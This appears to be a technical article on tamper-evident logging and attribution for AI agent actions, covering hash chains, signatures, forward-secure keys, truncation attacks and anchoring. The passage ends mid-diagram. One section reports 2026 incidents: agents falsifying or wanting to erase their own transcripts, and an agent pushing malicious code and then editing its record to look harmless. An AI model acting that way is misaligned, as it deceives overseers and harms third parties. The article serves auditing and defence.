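# Tamper-evident attribution reports for autonomous agent activity

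## What an attribution report is and who might alter it

AI agents are programs, most of them built around a language model, that act for someone who approves few of the individual steps. They search, place orders, edit files and send messages, and they hand parts of the work to other agents, which may belong to other companies. Attribution means establishing afterwards which agent did what, for whom and on whose authority. A customer who disputes a purchase needs it, and so do two firms that disagree about whose agent exceeded its instructions.

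An attribution report is based on the log, an ordered collection of records that each describe one event, such as a request, a delegation, a tool call or a result. The log is usually written by the harness, the code that runs the agent and calls tools for the model. The harness belongs to the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness was the only writer of the record. An auditor, anyone who was not present and must judge afterwards what happened, therefore works from documents written by interested parties, who Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) note in *HANSARD* are also the suspects.

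A log or report is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect that someone has altered it. It need not prevent the alteration. Most of the cryptography is older than AI agents, and cloud providers already use it for their own logs. The new element is that agents take consequential, disputable actions of a kind that only human operators and cloud services used to take, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out.

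### Several meanings of "attribution"

The term "attribution report" has no settled definition, and researchers use "attribution" alone in at least three senses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as causal responsibility, meaning which agents and principals (the people or organisations agents act for) caused an outcome by their actions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses it to mean identifying the operator of an unknown agent from the agent's outward behaviour. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) ties each action to the delegation under whose authority it ran, even if a malicious document steered the agent into doing something the delegating person never wanted.

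Causal responsibility is much the hardest of these to establish, even with a good log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had experts mark which agent was at fault. The best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Today's models would probably do better, but the difficulty in that experiment was inferring fault from the logs, not obtaining them. Sardianos and colleagues distinguish what occurred, what caused it, and who is answerable. They argue that each question needs its own standard of evidence and that regulators and courts require an answer to the last. Protecting records against alteration directly helps establish what occurred. It helps with the other two questions only because nobody can reason soundly about cause or blame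 from an altered record.

The closest published match to an attribution report is the audit verdict that Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define. It has five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ):

- s is the action under audit;
- c is the context in which the agent took it;
- ν is the ruling on whether it complied with a stated policy;
- r is the responsible component, or chain of them;
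- σ is the guarantee that protects the supporting record against alteration.

They hold that a verdict missing any one part is incomplete or untrustworthy, and that the first four parts depend on σ, because a record that seems to settle everything else may have changed without detection. Of the approaches they surveyed, only two offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

An attribution report can be defined as a statement of which agent did what, for whom and under what delegated authority, together with the records that support it. The definition leaves out any ruling on compliance, which is a matter for a court, a regulator or the parties' contract. The statement and the records can go wrong separately. An auditor may hold the exact text that an investigator signed, but that text may rest on a log that somebody had already edited. Usually, no single party holds all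 the records. Sardianos and colleagues note that the duties regulators impose on high-risk AI assume an operator in control of its own logs, whereas in a chain of agents from several organisations no party has the whole account.

### A flight booking gone wrong

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's protocol standards body, describes a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent turns to a booking agency's agent, which turns to an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents is at fault, and so does not know whom to ask for a refund.

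This version of the example adds one more agent and a known culprit. Agent A works for the user, B for the booking agency and C for the airline. B has a sub-agent, B1.

| Record | Event | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| r0 | The user asks A for a cheap economy fare | A's operator |
| r1 | A delegates the booking to B | A's operator |
| r2 | B sends B1 to search for fares | B's operator |
| r3 | B1 returns the fares it found, economy seats among them | B's operator |
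| r4 | B orders a ticket from C | B's operator |
| r5 | C issues a non-refundable business-class ticket | C's operator |
| r6 | B reports the booking to A | B's operator |
| r7 | A reports to the user | A's operator |

B ordered business class, and r4 recorded that correctly. Later, with a refund claim on the way, B's operator changes "business" in r4 to "economy". C's operator logged the ticket but kept no copy of the order. Anyone who reads the eight records in sequence will conclude that B placed the right order and the airline's agent issued the wrong ticket.

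Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, lists what an auditor should be able to learn about any such action: who requested it, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, with what tool, under whose authority, and against which set of constraints. Besanson wants every entry in the log to carry the answers as an attribution tuple,

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩.

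P is the call chain [p₀, p₁, …, pₖ], which begins with the person or organisation that made the original request and adds one agent at each hand-over. The planner chose the action and the executor issued the call, and the two can differ: B decided on a fare search and B1 carried it out. C_eval is the set of constraints that the system actually checked for this call, with the outcomes. The remaining term, auth, is the authority that all members of the chain have in common:

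authₖ = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ).

Each hand-over adds another set to the intersection, so authority can shrink along the chain and can never grow.

For the order in r4, P is [user, A, B], B is both planner and executor, and the tool is C's ordering interface. B's account with the airline may allow it to buy any seat on the aircraft, but the user allowed an economy fare, so auth contains only economy fares. Comparing the tuple with the true r4 shows that B is at fault, because its order fell outside auth. If the edited r4 is used instead, the order appears to be within auth, and r5 becomes the first record that conflicts with the user's request.

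Many logs lack the information for such a tuple even when nobody has altered them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) observes that systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf in the same way as a call by the user, so the log does not show which of them acted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related failure, the "attribution gap", in which every hop in a workflow carries a valid identity but no log preserves the chain from the final action back to the task a human approved. Besanson adds "attribution dilution", in which each action is traceable but its link to the original request becomes unclear after several hand-overs. This happens when an orchestrating agent condenses a worker's log into "the agent decided X". An auditor who finds a gap in a report therefore has to consider poor record-keeping before suspecting tampering.

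### Hashes, signatures and keys

Nearly every mechanism for protecting logs uses the same few building blocks. The first is the hash, or digest, a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, which Bindschaedler and colleagues use for agent records, turns an input of any length into a 256-bit digest. NIST, the US standards institute, calls the functions in its hashing standard secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Any change to a message will almost certainly change its digest, so replacing "business" with "economy" in r4 gives it a new and unrelated-looking digest. According to *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012), digests are used to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was generated. They don't show whether a record was true in the first place. Computing a hash also requires no secret,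 so B's operator can edit r4, hash the new text and replace the old hash. An auditor can detect the change only by checking r4 against a copy of the old hash from a place B's operator could not reach.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret. NIST's *Digital Signatures* says it gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show signed data to a third party as evidence of who signed it, and that the signatory cannot easily disown it later, which is called non-repudiation. A signature protects against changes by everyone except the signer. If B's operator has the only copy of a signed r4, it can edit the record and sign it again, and the new signature will verify just as well. If somebody else holds the first version, B's operator has to explain why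 it signed two conflicting versions.

Signing depends on a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The signer uses a secret private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, as TechTarget's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* explains. Publishing the public key is safe because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. The signature check doesn't establish whose key it is, so an auditor needs a trustworthy list that links keys to organisations. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent's owner checks each signature against a registry of service identities. Even with a perfect registry, a valid signature shows only that someone used the key. Agents seldom guard their own keys, so a record signed by "agent B" in practice comes from whoever controls the machines of B's operator, or from whoever stole the key.

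### Kinds of alteration

Changing a word in r4 is the plainest thing B's operator could do, and it has other options.

| Alteration | In the flight case |
|---|---|
| Rewriting | B's operator changes "business" to "economy" in r4 |
| Deletion | It removes r3, which lists the economy seats B knew about |
| Insertion | It adds a record in which A approves an upgrade |
| Reordering | It moves r3 behind r4, so that B seems to have ordered before it knew of any economy seat |
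| Cutting off the end | It drops r6, and the log stops at the order |
| Replacing a whole log | It discards all four of its records and writes four new ones that agree with each other |
| Relinking a delegation | It leaves the wording of r4 alone and attaches the order to another customer's request, which did ask for business class |
| Showing readers different versions | It gives the airline's auditor an r4 with "business" and A's auditor an r4 with "economy" |

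Published threat models cover most of this table. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, defines a game in which the attacker receives the complete log and may change, delete, insert, reorder or truncate records. The attacker wins if the result still matches a final digest kept outside the log store. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider editing, deletion, reordering and what they call equivocation, which means giving different verifiers histories that share a beginning and then diverge. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) also considers an attacker who cuts off the end of a log or inserts forged entries. None of these lists has a separate entry for relinking, which is technically a rewrite of one field, the reference from a record to the event before it. It deserves its own line because those references join one organisation's log to another's,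 and changing one can move an action under someone else's authority without altering the action's description.

The alterations differ in the traces they leave. If the records are numbered, deleting one from the middle leaves a gap. A log with its last record removed looks like any shorter log, and a competent replacement of the whole log leaves no visible inconsistencies. When readers receive different versions, each version looks sound on its own, and only a comparison between readers would reveal the deception.

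All eight alterations change a record or a log that once had different contents. A record that was false when written has no earlier version. Suppose B's harness had sent the business-class order and logged "economy" in the same moment. The auditor would see the same r4 as after the later edit, but any check for alteration would rightly pass because nobody altered anything. Dai and colleagues point out that the protection a harness can give its own log shows only that the record has not changed, and cannot show that it was true. *AuthGuard-R* assumes in its game that a trusted component creates the records correctly, and gives no assurance that every event reached the log. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues can still protect entries written before an attacker takes control of the machine, but it cannot guarantee the truth of anything written afterward.

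### Who could do it

B's operator has the most options for altering the report because it controls the harness, the storage and usually the signing key. It can do everything listed in the table to its own log. In Figuera's threat model, such an adversary controls the agent's runtime, the network path, and any monitoring or audit system on the operator's side, but does not control the signing keys of the services the agent calls. B's operator can therefore rewrite everything it holds, but it cannot produce a statement in the airline's name or take back a copy that someone else has already received.

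The other operators cannot reach B's log without breaking in, but they keep logs of their own and may have reasons to alter them. A's operator might face the refund claim itself. If it rewrote both the user's request in r0 and the delegation in r1 to read "any cabin", the authority in the tuple would widen and the business-class order would look permissible. C's operator could insert a record of a business-class order that it never received. Either operator could also withhold its records. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary, or of operators who collude across all the roles.

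Some operators leave storage to an outside log keeper. If B signs each record, a keeper without B's key cannot rewrite or invent records. It can still lose or reorder them, stop the log early, or give one reader an old copy and another a new one. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore trust the audit store only in part and want the services' own records to corroborate it. Sardianos and colleagues assume a worse case, a "colluding recorder" that controls part of the logging machinery and omits, reorders or fabricates entries. They conclude that nobody can defeat it inside a single organisation's systems. At most, an auditor can hope that the recorder's records conflict with someone else's.

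Someone who steals a signing key can forge records that verify. The thief can also backdate them to before the theft, so revoking the key does not automatically discredit them. Figuera discusses this kind of backdating for services whose keys have leaked. Forgeries harm honest parties, but a dishonest party can also use the possibility of theft as an excuse. For example, if B's operator is confronted with two signed versions of r4, the operator can claim that a thief made the unfavourable one.

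The last party that might alter a report is the agent itself, which may have write access to the directory that holds its log, or to public pages where its activity serves as the record. Figuera assumes that an attacker who has taken over an agent can edit its local logs, traces and outputs at will. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 showed that the attacker need not be a person outside the system.

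### Agents and their own records in summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a security benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other began communicating, and how about 700 of them joined the attack. The evidence was split between the two companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* notes that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the source, and attribution came only when the two companies' investigations were connected.

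METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that at least 20% of the agents in its data expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, the logs of their own runs. This figure is uncertain because it comes from an automated classifier that the investigators think applied the criterion too narrowly. Earlier counts with looser criteria, which included some other kinds of tampering with the scoring, gave about 50%. Far fewer agents acted on the interest. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) were inaccurate in places about what the agent had done. All the instances the investigators noticed were small tests, though they warn that subtler ones would have been harder to see. Agents that gave a reason said they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not a human reader, but the check they were trying to get past did not exist.

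The misleading entries in those transcripts were written during the run, so a hash or signature over the finished file would still have verified. Some agents also wanted to remove earlier entries, which would have altered the record after it was written. METR saw no evidence that any had succeeded by 13 July, when the review period ended, but could not rule it out for the days after.

The other incident involved alteration after the fact. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a cyber security exercise in which the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched the developers' misuse filters off. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. When someone publicly challenged the submission,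 the agent "edited its earlier activity to appear harmless" and considered carrying on under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI cautions that it saw few such events, under unusual conditions, and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler saw the incident as a problem of evidence. Investigators ordinarily treat logs and repository histories as traces of the conduct they are investigating, but this agent could rewrite some of them. The firm suggests that organisations ask whether an agent needs write access to systems that may later serve as evidence, and keep independent, unchangeable logs if it does. In the same exercise, later agents also found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind, so a report that identified agents by account name would have attributed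 the work of several agents to one.

In both incidents the agents did the tampering. Neither investigation describes an operator that rewrote its own log to shift the blame, as B's operator does. This is only weak evidence that operators don't do so, because an operator that edits an unprotected log may leave no trace for an outsider to find.

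## Sealing a log so that later edits show

A seal is a value that the writer of a log computes from its records, so that a record edited later no longer matches the value. The simplest kind of seal is a hash chain.

### The hash chain

If B's harness stored a separate hash beside each record, somebody who edited r4 would have to replace only one hash. In a hash chain, each hash covers both a record and the hash before it:

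hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, rᵢ is the record, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash that belongs to the previous record in the same log. The first record has no predecessor, so the writer uses a fixed starting value h0, for example 32 zero bytes. B's operator keeps r2, r3, r4 and r6 (r5 is in the airline's log), which gives four hashes:

- h2 = H(h0, r2)
- h3 = H(h2, r3)
- h4 = H(h3, r4)
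- h6 = H(h4, r6)

The last one, h6, depends on every bit of all four records, because each earlier hash went into the next.

Suppose somebody changes "business" to "economy" in r4, producing r4′, but leaves the stored hashes unchanged. The auditor recomputes the chain from h0.

| Record | Stored hash | Recomputed hash | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2 | h2 | H(h0, r2) = h2 | Yes |
| r3 | h3 | H(h2, r3) = h3 | Yes |
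| r4′ | h4 | H(h3, r4′) = h4′ | No |
| r6 | h6 | H(h4′, r6) = h6′ | No |

Nobody edited r6, but its recomputed hash doesn't match either, because the auditor computed it from h4′ instead of h4. To find the edit, the auditor can recompute each record's hash from the stored hash before it. H(h4, r6) still equals h6, so the only mismatch is at r4.

Deleting r3, moving it after r4 or inserting an approval for an upgrade breaks the chain in the same way. So does attaching the order to another customer's request, if the hashed record includes the reference to the request. Dropping r6 from the end does not break the chain, because r2, r3 and r4 with their hashes still form a valid, shorter chain.

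### Recomputing the chain, and what a signature adds

Since hashing needs no secret, B's operator can edit r4, compute h4′ and h6′, and store them in place of h4 and h6. All four hashes will then match when the auditor checks them. With the chain alone, the auditor can detect storage errors and edits by someone who can change the records but not the hashes. If someone can write to the whole file, the auditor needs an old copy of h6 from elsewhere to detect their edits. That 32-byte value is enough to detect a change to any of the four records, which is why log keepers deposit such values with outsiders.

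B's operator could also sign the chain. One signature on h6 covers all four records. A storage company or an intruder without the private key can still rehash the chain after an edit, but cannot sign h6′. B's operator holds the key, so it can do both. As with a single signed record, the signature makes the operator's own edits detectable only if somebody else, such as A's operator, already has the signed h6.

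### One record, one string of bytes

Hash functions work on bytes, whereas log records are structured data, often in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The same JSON object can be written in many ways:

- `{"cabin":"business","fare":900}`
- `{ "fare": 900.0, "cabin": "business" }`

Software that reads JSON gets the same two fields and values from both lines, but their SHA-256 digests are unrelated. Databases and log tools routinely reorder fields and reformat numbers. Unless entries are put into a fixed form before hashing, B's log could fail the auditor's check although nobody had changed its content, and an operator caught editing the log could blame the database.

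RFC 8785 (2020) defines the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which produces a single string of bytes for each object. It sorts the fields by name, drops optional spaces, and allows only one way of writing each number and special character. Under JCS, both lines above come out as the first one. JCS handles numbers as floating-point values, which cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³. The numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 produce the same bytes, so changing one to the other would leave the hash unchanged. A log should therefore store long numeric identifiers as text.

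### The Agent Audit Trail format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a JSON log format that combines these parts for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and not a standard. Sharif intends it for the standards track, but the IETF's page for the first revision of the draft lists it as an individual document with no RFC stream, which means that none of the bodies that publish RFCs had taken it up. Revision 01 is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

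Every record has twelve mandatory fields.

| Fields | Content |
|---|---|
| `record_id`, `parent_record_id` | Identifiers of this record and of the one before it |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version`, `session_id` | Which agent acted, in which software version and session |
| `timestamp` | When the event occurred |
| `action_type`, `action_detail` | One of seven types, such as a tool call, a delegation or an error, with its details |
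| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| `trust_level` | How strongly others have verified the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 |
| `record_phase` | Whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| `prev_hash` | Hash of the previous record |

The chaining rule is

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1)))),

where "hex" means writing the digest as 64 hexadecimal characters. Each record thus contains the hash of its predecessor. Since the predecessor contains a `prev_hash` of its own, the effect is the same as in the chain above, except at the end. No later record holds the hash of the last one, so if B's log stopped at r6, somebody could edit r6 without breaking any link. Sharif recommends a closing record that contains a hash over all the chain values. The closing record then becomes the unprotected last one, and only a signature can cover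 it. Signatures are optional in the format. A signature covers the whole record apart from the signature itself, including `prev_hash`, so a signature on the latest record also covers everything before it.

In this format r4 would not contain the word "business", because Sharif, to protect privacy, forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records. B's order would appear as a tool call with the tool's name and a hash of the parameters. The text of the order would be in a separate store, if B's operator kept it at all. An edit to that store alone would be detectable, because the text would no longer match the hash in r4. If the text is gone, the auditor has only the hash, but in a simple case could still hash the few orders that B might have sent and see which one matches.

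To check a session, a verifier recomputes each `prev_hash`, checks any signatures, and confirms that timestamps never go backwards and that each record lists the right parent. Sharif tells verifiers to flag any mismatch as tampering, but also lists crashes and storage corruption among the causes of broken chains. A broken link is therefore evidence that something changed, but doesn't establish who or what caused it. Sharif also allows placeholders for lawfully deleted records, and verifiers are meant to accept the breaks these cause in the chain.

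By Sharif's figures, it takes about 0.1 milliseconds to put a record into canonical form, 0.01 milliseconds to hash it and one or two milliseconds to sign it. This delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its language model. But the same speed lets anyone who holds the key forge records quickly. A busy agent produces perhaps 10,000 records a day, and its operator could rehash and re-sign all of them in about twenty seconds.

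### Replacing the key after every record

Sharif's draft does not call for a new key after each record. An intruder who breaks into B's machine after the booking and copies the signing key can therefore do everything that B's operator can, including rewriting r4. In a 1997 technical report on this problem, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity, which means that an intruder who obtains the current key still cannot forge entries from before the break-in. The logging machine achieves this by regularly replacing its key with the output of a one-way function applied to that key, then erasing the old key. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so the intruder can compute later keys from the current one but not earlier keys.

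A year later Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined this idea with a hash chain. They used message authentication codes (MACs), which resemble signatures except that the same secret key both makes and checks the tag. Leaving out the encryption that they also applied, the machine does three things for each record:

1. It extends the chain: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).
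2. It computes a tag over the new chain value: zᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ).
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and overwrites kᵢ.

Before logging starts, the machine shares the first key with a trusted computer elsewhere, which can later derive the rest of the keys and check every tag.

In B's log the four records use the keys k2, k3, k4 and k6. An intruder who arrives just after r4 finds k6, the key for the next record, in memory. To edit r4 without detection, the intruder would need to make a new tag with k4, which cannot be derived from k6. But the intruder can write anything from r6 onward.

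This restrains B's operator only if the operator turned dishonest after B's harness erased k4. Schneier and Kelsey considered such cases, including a computer whose controller may later want to "rewrite history". If the harness erased k4 within moments of the order, the operator cannot forge r4 a week later when the refund claim arrives. But an auditor cannot observe an erasure, and an operator that secretly kept a copy of the first key can regenerate all the others.

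MACs have another drawback when several organisations are involved, because whoever can check the tags can also make them. If B's operator gave A's auditor the first key, the auditor could forge B's entire log, and B's operator could claim that the auditor had forged any awkward record. Jason Holt's Logcrypt (2006) replaced the MACs with digital signatures, so that outsiders can check a log without being able to forge it.

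Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that seldom contact a trusted computer, such as an electronic wallet that occasionally connects to a bank. They wrote that a machine with a constant and reliable connection should instead send each entry away as it is created. Most agents are online whenever they work, so forward integrity is better used to supplement sending evidence elsewhere than to replace it.

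### Cutting off the end

*A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) described two attacks that the schemes of the previous decade had left open. One exploits a shortcut in checking. Schneier and Kelsey had argued that a correct tag on any chain value in effect covers all the entries before it, so a reader with a copy of the log could recompute the chain and ask the trusted computer to confirm only the last tag. Suppose an intruder arrives after r4, changes that record and recomputes h4′, but leaves the old tag z4. The machine then adds r6, and the intruder makes a valid tag z6 with k6. The chain is consistent and the last tag is correct, so the edit is found only when somebody checks every tag and sees that z4 doesn't match h4′. Ma and Tsudik call this delayed detection, because the trusted computer can still find the edit once it has the full log.

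The other is the truncation attack, in which an intruder deletes the last records together with their tags. An intruder would naturally do this because the latest entries describe the break-in. If r4 and r6 disappear from B's log, r2 and r3 remain with valid hashes and valid tags. The older schemes could not detect the attack because each of their tags covers the log up to one record, and no tag covers the whole log. The trusted computer cannot determine how many records to expect, because most systems write an entry when something happens rather than at a fixed rate.

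Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters. Schneier and Kelsey knew that an intruder could delete entries, and expected the trusted computer to notice at the next contact. Their reasoning works for a log that continues to grow, because the intruder in B's machine has only the key that follows k6, and a record sealed with that key will not verify directly after r3. Hoang, Wu and Yuan, in *Faster Yet Safer* (2022), also say that truncation only delays detection. They mention that an administrator can shorten the delay by having the machine seal a known message just before each audit.

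But B's log is finished, so nobody expects it to grow. With r4 and r6 gone, it looks like a session in which B searched for fares and then stopped. A missing closing record would be a warning sign, but a crash can also leave a log without one. Under Sharif's draft, monitoring software should add a substitute closing record to such "orphaned" sessions, so an auditor might easily mistake a truncated log for a crashed one.

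Ma and Tsudik's solution is a single tag for the entire log, an aggregate authenticator, which the machine updates with each record:

μᵢ = H(μᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(kᵢ, rᵢ))

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end. After each update, the machine erases the key and the individual MAC and overwrites the old μ with the new one. Once r6 is in the log, B's machine holds only μ6 and the next key. An intruder who wants to present r2 and r3 as the complete log needs the matching tag, μ3. Recovering it from μ6 would require reversing the hash function, and recomputing it would require k2 and k3, which the machine has erased. Keeping μ6 wouldn't help, because it matches only the full set of four records.

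The log also has an opening record and a closing record. The machine registers the opening record with the trusted computer, so an intruder cannot delete everything and claim that no log ever existed. The closing record shows whether the log ended normally or somebody interrupted it.

Ma and Tsudik give a version with MACs and another with signatures, and compare them with the earlier schemes as follows.

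| Scheme | Exposes truncation | Prevents delayed detection | Works without an online trusted server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellare and Yee | No | No | No |
| Schneier and Kelsey | No | No | No |
| Holt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ma and Tsudik, MACs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ma and Tsudik, signatures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The MAC version fails in the third column because a dishonest reader who has the checking key can alter the log and fool other readers. The machine therefore keeps a second aggregate tag under a key it shares only with the trusted computer. The signature version avoids this problem but was slow when Ma and Tsudik tested it on a laptop of the time. Sealing one entry took about 6 to 30 milliseconds, depending on the signature scheme, and checking 10,000 entries took 21 seconds to five and a half minutes.

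Later designs made the MAC version need much less computation. Hoang and colleagues combine the individual tags with XOR, a bit-by-bit operation that takes almost no computation, where Ma and Tsudik use a hash. XOR is safe here only because every record has its own key. It ignores order, so an intruder could swap two records that shared a key without changing the result.

An aggregate tag can only verify the log as a whole. If B's operator had edited r4, the auditor would learn that something in the log had changed, but not what. Storing a tag with every record would show which one changed, but *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* points out that this can make truncation possible again, because an intruder who finds an old tag in the file can restore it and delete everything that came later. Nitro, the logging system in that paper, saves an encrypted copy of the running tag from time to time.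 With copies from after r3 and after r6, the auditor could tell that r2 and r3 are intact and that the change is in r4 or r6.

### The gap between event and seal

All these schemes protect a record from the moment the machine seals it. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that on Linux this happens after the event, although the schemes' designers had assumed the two happened together. When a program asks the operating system to do something, the kernel (the core of the system) creates a log record and places it in a buffer, and a separate program later fetches and seals it. Paccagnella and colleagues put the delay at 25 to 250 milliseconds. An intruder who gains full control of the machine during that time can remove the records of the break-in from the buffer before they are sealed. The remaining log still verifies, because the missing records never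 entered the chain. Hoang and colleagues add that the delay grows with the load on the machine, so an attack that sets off a burst of events gives the intruder more time.

Paccagnella and colleagues built KennyLoggings, a logger that computes a MAC for each record inside the kernel before the record enters the buffer, and then changes the key. This slowed log-intensive applications by 8% to 11%. Hoang and colleagues later measured a slowdown of 8.8% to 10.7% on two web servers, a load balancer and a database, and reduced it to between 4.4% and 5.9% with a single aggregate tag. These programs generated roughly 3,000 to 11,000 log events per second. An agent that logs 10,000 events in a day could seal each one immediately with almost no slowdown.

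Agent logs can have the same gap, though. Sharif's draft lets agents that take more than 1,000 actions per second collect records in batches and compute the hashes afterwards, so each batch can be edited until then. Even with a slow agent, some time passes between B's order going out and the harness sealing r4, unless the harness has to write the record first.

Records can also disappear in this gap without an attacker. In the stress tests in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, existing tamper-evident loggers lost up to 98% of records because they could not keep up. Nitro, which computes its tags separately on each processor core, lost almost none. An overloaded logger's seal would still verify despite the missing records, since it covers only what the logger processed.

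### What a valid seal proves

A valid seal proves only that records made before the writer was compromised have not changed since, and only if the scheme changes its keys as it goes and the machine erased the old ones. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes control, because from then on the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey repeats the caveat that such logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy at the time of writing.

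In the flight case, the value of the seal therefore depends on who the suspect is. If the suspect is an outsider who broke into B's machine the day after the booking, a valid seal shows that r4 is unchanged since B's harness wrote it. If the suspect is B's operator, the writer may have been dishonest from the first record, so the guarantee may cover no records. The operator could have kept the first key and resealed the log after the edit, or had the harness write "economy" in the first place. The auditor's check would succeed in both cases.

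## Fixing a log's contents outside its writer's control

B's operator can recompute and re-sign its whole log, so an auditor can detect the operator's edits only with a copy of h6 that left the operator's control before the edits. An anchor is a hash of a log, such as this copy of h6, deposited with a party that the log's writer does not control.

A neutral service that also certifies when it received the hash is a better choice for keeping it than A's or C's operator. Both operators are parties to the dispute, and neither could easily prove when it received the hash.

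### Trusted timestamps

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes ways to date digital files, which can be changed without leaving a physical trace. It first describes a naive solution, a "digital safety-deposit box", in which the client sends the document to a service that records the date and time and keeps a copy. The service then sees every document, and everyone has to trust it to keep the copies and dates honestly. In the schemes the paper proposes, the client sends only a hash. One of them chains the hashes from successive clients into a single list, so that nobody can feasibly insert an entry later.

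According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and prints its current hash in the New York Times. To backdate a document, Surety would have to alter every library's copy of the newspaper. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, is simpler. A time-stamping authority signs the client's hash together with the time. Nothing needs to be published, but the auditor has to trust the authority's clock and key.

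Either kind of timestamp establishes that certain bytes existed by a certain time. *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, by Haber and Stornetta, says the document existed "in exactly its current form" at the stated time. An anchor made on h6 at midnight would show that B's four records existed by then with exactly their present wording. It would not show when B's harness wrote them, since the operator could have made up all four at 11:55 p.m. If a record contains a value that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the hash in that morning's newspaper, it must have been written after that value became known.

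An anchor also does not show that only one version existed. B's operator could anchor a log with "business" and another with "economy" on the same night, and later produce whichever suits the dispute. A service that receives only hashes would not detect this. To rule it out, the auditor needs a list of everything B's operator has anchored, which a shared log can supply.

### The anchoring interval

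Suppose B's operator anchors its log every midnight. B orders the ticket at 14:00, the refund claim arrives at 16:00, and the operator edits r4 at 18:00. At midnight the operator anchors h6′. No outside party held h6, so every later check succeeds. If the claim had arrived the next morning, the anchor would already have covered the original r4, and the edit would be detectable.

An edit escapes detection if no anchor falls between the writing of the record and the edit. Let Δ be the time between anchors and d the delay before the edit. If the record is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, the chance of escape is

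1 − d/Δ for d < Δ, and zero for longer delays.

For an edit after four hours, daily anchors give a chance of 1 − 4/24, or about 83%. Hourly anchors reduce it to zero.

Each anchor is a single hash, so anchoring often adds little overhead. B's harness could even anchor r4 before it sends the order. But B's operator runs the schedule, and could skip an anchor when it needs time to edit the log, then blame a network failure. The other operators therefore have to know when anchors are due and ask about missing ones.

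### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To check r4 against an anchored h6, the auditor needs h3, r4 and every later record in the chain. In B's small log, the only later record is r6. In a busy booking agency's log, there could be thousands of later records about other customers, which the agency has good reasons to withhold.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. Suppose that the three operators in the flight case send each record to a shared log as they create it, and that an outside company, the log keeper, stores r0 to r7 in that order. The log keeper hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

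```
                    T8
            /                \
        n0123                n4567
       /     \              /     \
    n01       n23        n45       n67
   /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
  n0   n1   n2   n3    n4   n5   n6   n7
```

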